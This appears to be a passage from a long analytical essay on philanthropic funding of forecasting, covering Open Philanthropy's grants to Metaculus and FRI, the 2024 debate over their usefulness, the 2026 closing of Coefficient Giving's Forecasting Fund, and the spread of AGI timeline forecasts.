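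The public scores give more direct evidence, and they don't suggest that forecasters were trying to please a funder. The Metaculus AI forecasts that Prieto scored in July 2023 did poorly and underestimated progress on benchmarks. Forecasters who wanted to encourage a foundation's worries about AI would more likely have overestimated it. But Open Philanthropy's best-known median estimate for transformative AI was then about thirty years away, so it isn't obvious which error would have pleased the foundation.

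Nine months after the poor result, Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus another $2.75 million and credited it with a strong track record. Metaculus could have a strong record overall and a weaker one on AI, because it forecasts many other things. The weaker record is more relevant to decisions about AI, but the grant's published description leaves it out.

FRI is the best counterexample to the fear that funded groups will hide unwelcome results. It published the superforecasters' very low estimates of AI risk while Open Philanthropy was paying for its research, and then received a prize and a larger grant. Its main grants rose from an average of $2.1 million a year to $3.4 million a year. Open Philanthropy also took over funding for Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's report, and the review's estimate was far below Carlsmith's.

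In March 2024, Lifland wrote publicly that Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants seemed much less valuable than its AI safety grants, and called the platforms it had funded underwhelming. Two months later, Sage, with which he was affiliated, received its $550,000 grant from Open Philanthropy. His criticism did not prevent the grant, though Open Philanthropy may have decided on it before he wrote.

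These examples show that Open Philanthropy tolerated some dissent, which is reassuring but not conclusive. There would be no such example from a group that toned down its findings to protect a grant, or from a sceptical group that never applied because it expected to be rejected. FRI's results were also only partly unwelcome, since its experts gave much higher estimates than its superforecasters.

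A better test would post identical questions on platforms that Open Philanthropy funded and platforms it did not. Tereick confirmed that it had not funded Manifold, so the test could compare Metaculus with Manifold. If their forecasts consistently differed on AI questions but not on others, that would need explaining. Funding still might not be the cause, because the two sites attract different people and reward them differently.

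A comparison of Metaculus before and after its 2022 grant would be even harder to interpret, because ChatGPT came out six months later and gave forecasters everywhere a reason to change their minds about AI.

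## 2024 to 2026: the dispute over usefulness and the closing of the forecasting fund

When Open Philanthropy made forecasting an official grant area in February 2024, many people who replied to Tereick's announcement doubted it was a good idea. Most of them liked forecasting, and several were very good at it. They disagreed about whether forecasting had ever changed an important decision.

### The replies to the 2024 programme

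One reader, Grayden, thought forecasting appealed to curious people with scientific backgrounds who like games, and asked for a robust case that it was a good use of charitable money. Another reader, MWStory, asked about the progress of INFER, a platform that Open Philanthropy had supported through its $8 million grant to ARLIS. MWStory wanted to know who read INFER's reports, whether its questions matched the options policymakers had, and whether its staff were in regular contact with senior officials. People who forecast on a platform cannot see any of this, so they rarely discuss it.

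A third critic pointed out that superforecasters were far less worried about existential risk than most effective altruists, and thought it very unlikely that this had affected how the movement spent its money. Funders may have had good reasons to discount the superforecasters' opinion of AI, but if so, they were not using the forecasts to guide their decisions. The critic also thought many forecasts were too narrow to act on. For example, knowing that Vladimir Putin has a 26% chance of losing power within two years doesn't tell a reader what his departure would mean for Ukraine.

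Several people thought useful forecasts should attract paying customers. Michael Dickens replied that companies might refuse to buy even valuable forecasts, because an executive gets only a small share of the profit from a good forecast but all the embarrassment if it proves him wrong. MWStory asked why business owners, who would keep the profit, weren't buying them either.

Eli Lifland's criticism was the most detailed. He used "forecasting" to mean having many people answer questions quickly, with little incentive to explain their reasoning, as on Metaculus or in a prediction market. He excluded grants that were more about AI than forecasting, such as those to Epoch AI. He preferred to fund forecasting work closely connected to AI, partly because he personally estimated about a 15% chance of artificial superintelligence by 2027, with a median arrival date in the late 2030s.

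Lifland thought effective altruists overrated superforecasters. He guessed that 30% to 60% of full-time AI safety staff could become superforecasters if they put in the time. Superforecasters do relatively well on geopolitics but are obviously worse than chess experts at predicting the best chess move, and he was unsure where long-range questions about AI lay between those extremes. He also expected superforecasters to be significantly worse than grantmakers at predicting what a grant would achieve. If he was right, they would be little help with the decisions foundations make most often.

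He would rather have funded AI forecasting tools, or risk estimates by people with both relevant expertise and excellent forecasting records. He was also interested in questions whose answers would change what AI safety researchers work on. He later added that he was not confident the programme shouldn't exist, and that its scope differed from what he had expected.

Ozzie Gooen, who also works in forecasting, compared it to accounting, which rarely leads to a large, obvious decision but improves an organisation's direction. He thought effective altruists could reasonably spend 5% to 30% of their resources on research and tools for their own decisions, with perhaps a fifth of that, or 1% to 6% of all their resources, going to develop better research and tools. Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants, at about 1% of its spending, were at the bottom of that range.

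Gooen also thought that forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Samotsvety had already been valuable for effective altruists' decisions. Lifland replied that he would love this to be true and was open to a compelling analysis. Gooen then mentioned that he relied on prediction markets himself and that Open Philanthropy kept paying for forecasts on its own questions. Those repeated purchases are some evidence that the forecasts were useful, since Open Philanthropy could stop at any time. But it could also easily afford to keep buying forecasts that did little good.

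### Whether timelines research moved the money

Oliver Habryka made the strongest claim for forecasting. He wrote that work on AI timelines had been highly relevant to many people's decisions, and guessed that it had shifted more altruistic money in the previous few years than any other research.

Habryka did not say which work he meant. The best-known candidates are Cotra's report and Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" series. A few researchers spent months building the argument in each, and Metaculus played almost no part. Habryka mentioned the case for prediction markets separately, which suggests that he didn't mean them. Another reader, Mo Putera, asked whether Karnofsky's summary of the timelines reports would count as a robust case for funding forecasting. The summary makes a case for forecasting AI, but the forecasts it relies on came mostly from Open Philanthropy's own staff.

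So even if Habryka was right, it would be a mistake to credit forecasting platforms with the influence of these reports. At most, the platforms' dates may have made the reports more believable.

Habryka's guess is also hard to test, because he named no grants or donors. ChatGPT came out in the same period, and donors who saw it might have given more to AI safety without reading any timelines research. To separate the effect of the research from that of ChatGPT, someone would have to ask donors what they had read and when they changed their minds, or find large grants made before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 for which the funder cited a timelines report as a reason.

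Tereick answered the critics on 29 February 2024. He agreed that forecasts based on human judgment had been less successful than people might have expected ten years earlier, and promised to ask applicants why nobody else was paying for their work. He did not accept that the lack of a large industry proved such forecasts useless. Statistical forecasting is a large business in finance, marketing and sports. Forecasting based on human judgment might be a harder problem that no single company wants to pay to solve, because its competitors would benefit too.

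Tereick's one specific example of success was the XPT, which he was certain had affected some effective altruists' personal beliefs and, through those beliefs, careers and the use of money. This partly answers the critic who saw no effect from the superforecasters' low estimates, but Tereick did not say whose beliefs had changed or in which direction. He thought that if Open Philanthropy considered forecasting a success in five to ten years, careful thought about how forecasts improve decisions would probably have been crucial.

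### The closing of the fund

The separate programme lasted just over two years. In early 2026 its team was inviting proposals, due by 6 February, for AI systems that could forecast or help people reason. The team expected a typical grant to be between $100,000 and $1 million. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced in an update to its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. Staff would still evaluate the proposals they had received, but they expected to fund fewer projects than planned.

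The fund has been inactive since 30 March. Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as the AI fund, and will keep the old fund's page online as a record until the end of 2026. Neither notice gives a reason for the closure.

A general shortage of money probably does not explain why the Forecasting Fund closed. In Coefficient Giving's annual letter, published between the two dates, Berger wrote that nearly every fund had a higher budget in 2026. The letter does not mention the Forecasting Fund, but it describes grantmakers' time as scarce, so Coefficient may have wanted its staff to work on something else. It may also have decided that forecasting was a poor use of money, or that the people who fund AI safety should decide which forecasts they need.

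Coefficient's later grants could help distinguish these explanations. If it had lost faith in forecasting, its total spending on forecasting should fall sharply. If it had mainly reorganised, the total might stay about the same, with more going to forecasts about AI. It might also have concluded that AI systems would soon make human forecasters unnecessary, but then it would have had little reason to cut back a call for proposals to build such systems.

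One commenter on the closure expected it to make forecasting grants more useful, because they would now have to meet the same standards as a fund's other grants. A separate forecasting fund has its own budget, but within the AI fund, forecasting platforms compete directly with safety research for money. If Lifland's 2024 comparison was right, most forecasting grants of the old kind would lose that competition.

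The forecasting team's call for proposals shows that it had taken the critics' main point seriously. The team wrote that a candidate's chance of winning an election could rise from 45% to 60% without clear implications for what most people should do. It wanted more conditional forecasts, such as emissions under a particular carbon tax, and tools for breaking a vague question into parts that people could forecast. It also thought that a good record of accuracy often wouldn't be enough to convince decision-makers, who would also need to see the reasoning.

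### The case for ending the funding

After the closure, Marcus Abramovitch argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) that effective altruists should stop paying for forecasting altogether. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and had made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket, so he stood to gain status if people considered forecasting important. He had already compared forecasting to the card game Magic: The Gathering in the 2024 discussion, and had kept a draft of the longer argument for three years.

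Abramovitch thought forecasting enthusiasts, like cryptocurrency enthusiasts, had mistakenly started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems to solve with it. Funders could reasonably have made a few speculative grants in the hope of a large success, but that strategy requires them to stop when no success appears. He could point to hens freed from cages and about 200,000 lives saved by malaria nets, but he knew of hardly any case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision about something important. He thought funding continued because forecasting had become part of effective altruist culture. It is fun, and people can feel they are improving the world when they correct a market price from 57% to 53%.

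He also argued that if forecasts were useful, funders would spend most of the money on teams of forecasters or on subsidies for markets on important questions. Instead, they had paid for platforms and software.

To show that the field had been given a fair chance, Abramovitch estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on it. Published grants account for about half of that. Open Philanthropy's grants came to about $46 million by November 2025, including those from its AI budget, and unlisted grants might raise its total to about $51 million. For his estimate to be right, other donors must have given another $49 million. The Future Fund supported Metaculus, Founders Pledge has made many forecasting grants, and Abramovitch says effective altruists put millions into Manifold, partly as investments. This funding could add up to a large sum, but he gave no breakdown.

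Some of Abramovitch's individual figures were too high. He wrote that FRI had received tens of millions of dollars, but its known Open Philanthropy grants total about $18 million. He also wrote that Metaculus was still receiving millions every year, but Open Philanthropy's list showed no general grant to it after April 2024. He said the Swift Centre had received millions too. Someone from the centre replied that it had not, and that it earned most of its money from organisations that wanted to use forecasts. Abramovitch promised to correct this and said he had added up totals from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets. In 2024 he had guessed from memory that forecasting received about half as much money as animal welfare, while another reader had put it closer to a tenth.

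Abramovitch's argument would still hold if the true figure were $50 million, which is enough that one might hope for visible results. But it also depends on what results a funder should expect. One commenter objected that most forecasting money comes from people concerned with AI and the long-term future, who would otherwise have spent it on AI safety rather than on hen welfare or malaria nets. Another noted that Abramovitch's list of successes included laws on AI but no technical advances in AI safety. A funder who stopped funding everything without results as visible as those of malaria nets would also have to stop funding much AI research.

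The commenter who objected to the comparison guessed that perhaps $10 million a year of the money available for AI and the long-term future went to forecasting, and thought the total would reach even that only if it included projects like METR. If the only benefit were better AI grants by Coefficient, which committed $351 million to AI safety and related work in 2025, forecasting would have to make those grants about 2.8% more valuable to justify its cost. By Cotton-Barratt's reasoning about short and long timelines, this would take a change of about 17 percentage points in Coefficient's credence. If Coefficient gave $1 billion a year, ten points would be enough. It would not need a new change of that size every year, because it would keep benefiting for as long as it would otherwise have held the old opinion.

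### FRI's defence

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, wrote the longest reply. He shared many of Abramovitch's concerns and said forecasting had fallen far short of his long-held hopes. But he thought it had already affected important decisions, most of which he could not discuss.

Rosenberg wrote that FRI had completed research that Coefficient Giving commissioned to inform its grants directly. This is the kind of use Abramovitch thought was missing, but Rosenberg didn't name the research or any grant it had affected. His public example was the benchmark programme partly inspired by the XPT. Outside philanthropy, he wrote that FRI had influenced AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards as models become more capable, and had advised senior American national security officials.

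The secrecy may be unavoidable, since an AI company has good reasons not to publish its discussions of how someone might misuse its models. But outsiders cannot tell whether a forecast changed a policy or merely came up at a meeting. Rosenberg later added that FRI had shared most of its evidence with its funders and let them assess it. That leaves the judgment largely to the people who decided to fund the work, who know much more than outsiders but may have overrated forecasting from the start. If they did, nobody else has the evidence to correct their assessment.

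He also listed public reports and newspapers that had cited FRI, including the International AI Safety Report and *The Economist*. Citations are easier to verify and show that people found the forecasts worth mentioning, but a minister might have chosen the same policy without the forecasts. Rosenberg thought the fairest comparison was with policy institutes and groups that publish data, such as Epoch AI and Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread thinly over many users. He had been disappointed by most attempts to measure the impact of such groups and wanted FRI to do better.

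Rosenberg acknowledged that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated progress in AI. He thought it would be much more helpful if FRI could identify people who deserved trust, and its researchers were using their regular expert panel to look for them. He was surprised by how few experts in AI companies and AI policy expected the enormous changes that the leaders of those companies talk about. FRI therefore had too few experts with this view to compare their accuracy properly with everyone else's, and planned to recruit more.

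### What a funder buys

The person from the Swift Centre agreed with Abramovitch that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong things. That person would have given Metaculus hundreds of thousands of dollars to keep its forecasts available to everyone, and spent more on helping institutions use forecasts in their decisions. The Swift Centre had worked for leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. These clients meet the 2024 critics' demand for evidence that somebody will pay, but they don't show that the advice does good. Abramovitch suspected that helping AI companies might do harm.

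An employee of Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving and has made many forecasting grants, thought the argument confused four kinds of investment. The examples here are Open Philanthropy grantees that seem to fit each kind, though FRI and Metaculus do more than one:

| Investment | What the money buys | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | New techniques and experiments that make forecasts more accurate | FRI |
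| Diffusion | Wider use of forecasting, for instance through new platforms | INFER |
| Capacity | Formal forecasting inside influential institutions | RAND |
| Public goods | Good forecasts that effective altruists can use | Metaculus |

The employee, a superforecaster writing in a personal capacity, thought further spending on calibration was probably not worthwhile, because no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. If the true chance is 65%, the more precise forecast improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0004. Correcting larger errors could affect decisions. The XPT's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal in mathematics by the question's deadline, which it did, and a method that had raised this forecast to 30% could have changed someone's plans.

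Founders Pledge had recently paid an international security think tank to start making forecasts. The employee investigated that grant and found that almost everyone involved saw the forecasts as a by-product and valued having to write a clear question, bring disagreements into the open and break an argument into steps. If this is the main benefit, accuracy scores won't measure most of it, and a funder would have to find out whether the think tank's analysts reason better than before. The employee thought it was much too early to know.

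Abramovitch suggested that a funder could learn more by asking three smart people than by consulting a large crowd. This has some support because forecasters' errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.3, three people are worth about 1.9 independent forecasters and ten are worth 2.7, while a crowd of any size is worth at most about 3.3. A researcher who works with data from the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of study results, reported that most of the benefit comes from the first five or ten people.

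But the researcher drew the opposite conclusion about funding. People know how many forecasters to ask only because somebody studied the question. In the platform's data, averaging forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and small statistical corrections cut the remainder by another 60%, leaving about 16% of the original error. Those forecasts concern studies that social scientists know well. Another commenter doubted that a technical question on Metaculus would attract enough informed people to do as well. A third, who had posted many questions there, usually ignored the results because so few people answered.

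The same researcher was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. A funder could run a simple version by giving forecasts to a random half of its grantmakers before they decide, then comparing their choices with those of the other half. This would show whether the forecasts changed decisions, but not whether they improved them.

The discussion produced one example of forecasts that may have affected funding, though it concerned animal welfare. Open Philanthropy had investigated how hard it would be to produce affordable meat from cell cultures. One commenter thought its pessimistic findings had plausibly redirected millions of dollars to better projects, such as campaigns against cages. Another was unsure the findings had moved people in the right direction.

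### Forecasts by AI systems

Rosenberg's hopes depended partly on AI, which he expected to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. A policymaker could then upload confidential documents, ask exactly the question that mattered and get a detailed explanation. FRI's tests suggested that AI systems could match the best human forecasters within roughly a year if trends continued, and Coefficient's call for proposals also predicted that this would happen soon. If these predictions are right, a funder has less reason to maintain a volunteer platform.

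The evidence that AI systems have caught up with human forecasters is disputed. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025 in which bots scored worse than professional forecasters, although the difference in one quarter could easily have been chance. Individual bots were still behind on a more recent leaderboard. Several papers claim that language models beat superforecasters, but they test the models on questions whose answers are already known. A model may have seen the answer in its training data or found it in a search, which would make it look better at forecasting than it is.

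Cheap AI forecasts would not settle the dispute over usefulness either. If grantmakers ignored human forecasts because the forecasts covered the wrong questions or wouldn't have changed their plans, they could ignore AI forecasts for the same reasons, however many there were.

### Timelines forecasts in 2026

In mid-2026, a funder looking for a date for AGI could find forecasts spanning more than twenty years. The first two medians below come from Metaculus's list of AGI questions on 26 July. The next two come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), whose panel answered in April and May. The last comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

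| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,800 people on Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| About 1,900 people on Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| FRI's experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| FRI's superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |

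Much of the range in forecast dates comes from differences between the questions. Metaculus asks when a single AI system will pass a fixed list of tests. For weakly general AI, the tests include a university entrance exam in mathematics and an old video game. The harder question adds a robotic task, assembling a model car from written instructions, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date even if AI had already taken over most office work.

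FRI's definition does not require robots, but it is more demanding in another way. AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so it does not meet the definition until it masters the hardest one. If AI mastered these occupations at a steady rate from 2028 to 2052, it would master half of them by 2040 but would not meet FRI's definition until 2052. FutureSearch compared several well-known forecasters using a definition under which AI only has to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

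FRI's question also depends on most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists, which could take some time after it arrives. The 2050 median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the panel gave a median chance of 80%. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and an unconditional median after 2050. A funder who saw only the year 2050 would think the experts expected AGI sooner than they do.

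An automated coder is a much narrower milestone, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The engineers could still be useful at that point. Suppose a company could complete 10 projects a month with engineers alone, 11 with AI alone and 40 with both. It would prefer to keep both, but if it had to choose, it would give up the engineers, so it would have reached the milestone.

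Someone could therefore expect an automated coder in 2028, Metaculus's general system in 2032 and FRI's AGI in 2050 without contradiction. The forecasters would probably still disagree if they all answered the same question. Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, FRI recruits experts, and Kokotajlo's date is one person's judgment, informed by a model. Rosenberg's observation that typical experts have underestimated AI progress is a reason to move FRI's median earlier. But only short-range forecasts have been scored so far, so the scores don't show how many years to subtract.

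The forecasts also change quickly. In the three months to April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Measured from April 2026, that cut the expected time remaining from about three and a half years to just over two, so a two-year training programme that had seemed to leave ample time would now barely finish before the median date. Lifland, who forecasts with him, moved by a similar amount. According to FutureSearch, both had moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026. The next update from the AI Futures Project moved the dates slightly earlier still, with somewhat more confidence in the improved model.

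The choice between these forecasts can reverse a decision about how fast to spend. In the simplest calculation, with a 7% return, waiting makes sense only if the median arrival of AGI is more than about ten years away. By that rule, a funder would spend now if it used Metaculus's forecast of October 2032 and wait if it used FRI's forecast of 2050. Before acting on either, the funder would have to decide whether its money stops being useful when one system passes Metaculus's tests or when AI surpasses nearly every professional.

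### The reasons funders gave

In his letter for Coefficient Giving, chief executive Berger wrote that he had begun each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and each year it didn't. He cited Epoch AI's index of capabilities, METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, reports of AI systems doing substantial engineering work, and FRI's finding that progress had outpaced most forecasts.

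That last citation does use crowd forecasts, but in an unusual way. Berger treated the earlier forecasts as a record of what informed people had expected, and did not adopt any group's date for AGI. The record let him see how surprising the results were and who had been less surprised. Without one, almost anyone can claim afterwards to have expected rapid progress.

He wrote that Coefficient's leaders had lately been paying more attention to the possibility of short timelines and were looking for ways to act more urgently. But he gave other reasons for the largest increase he described, in grants for technical AI safety, which rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Better AI models had made experiments more practical, he wrote, and the field now lacked money and people more than ideas. A crowd forecast could have contributed to the sense of urgency, but he didn't say so in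 the letter.

In 2025 Coefficient also lost Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith, who had written its own forecasts. Berger was glad that other organisations could now support such work, but he felt a growing need for researchers who could turn it into a grant strategy, and was considering rebuilding the team. He saw a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a plan for spending money. Most of that gap would remain even if forecasts of AGI's arrival were more accurate.

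In September 2026, Coefficient Giving invited founders to start ambitious AI safety projects. The home page of its *Project Tailwind* says that the world is not ready for transformative AI and that nobody is responsible for some critical problems, but does not say when transformative AI will arrive. Someone who expected it in 2028 and someone who expected it in 2040 could both agree with the page, though they might choose different projects.

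The Long-Term Future Fund, which had given almost $35 million through more than 820 grants since 2017, closed in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF*, its outgoing lead mentioned very fast AI progress but cited no forecast of when AGI would arrive. The managers had other work that seemed more valuable, and some of the grants they most wanted to make were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund.

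EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million and lists forecasting among the fields it will support. Its founders argued for making grants quickly, citing an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that new AI fortunes could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy. They also cited her argument that the next 12 to 18 months would matter most for building organisations able to use the money. They gave no date for AGI. If the donations came much later than expected, the case for hurrying would be weaker, even if AGI was not delayed.

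Those fortunes depend on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) listed questions he had prepared for a strategy meeting that October. The first was how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter thought the chance was not that low and reported that the AI model Claude's estimate was 10%. Another claimed that AI systems were now superhuman forecasters and could supply the odds. A forecast on this question could be scored within two years, unlike a forecast of extinction, and funders could act on it by encouraging donors to sell shares sooner or by promising less money for future years.
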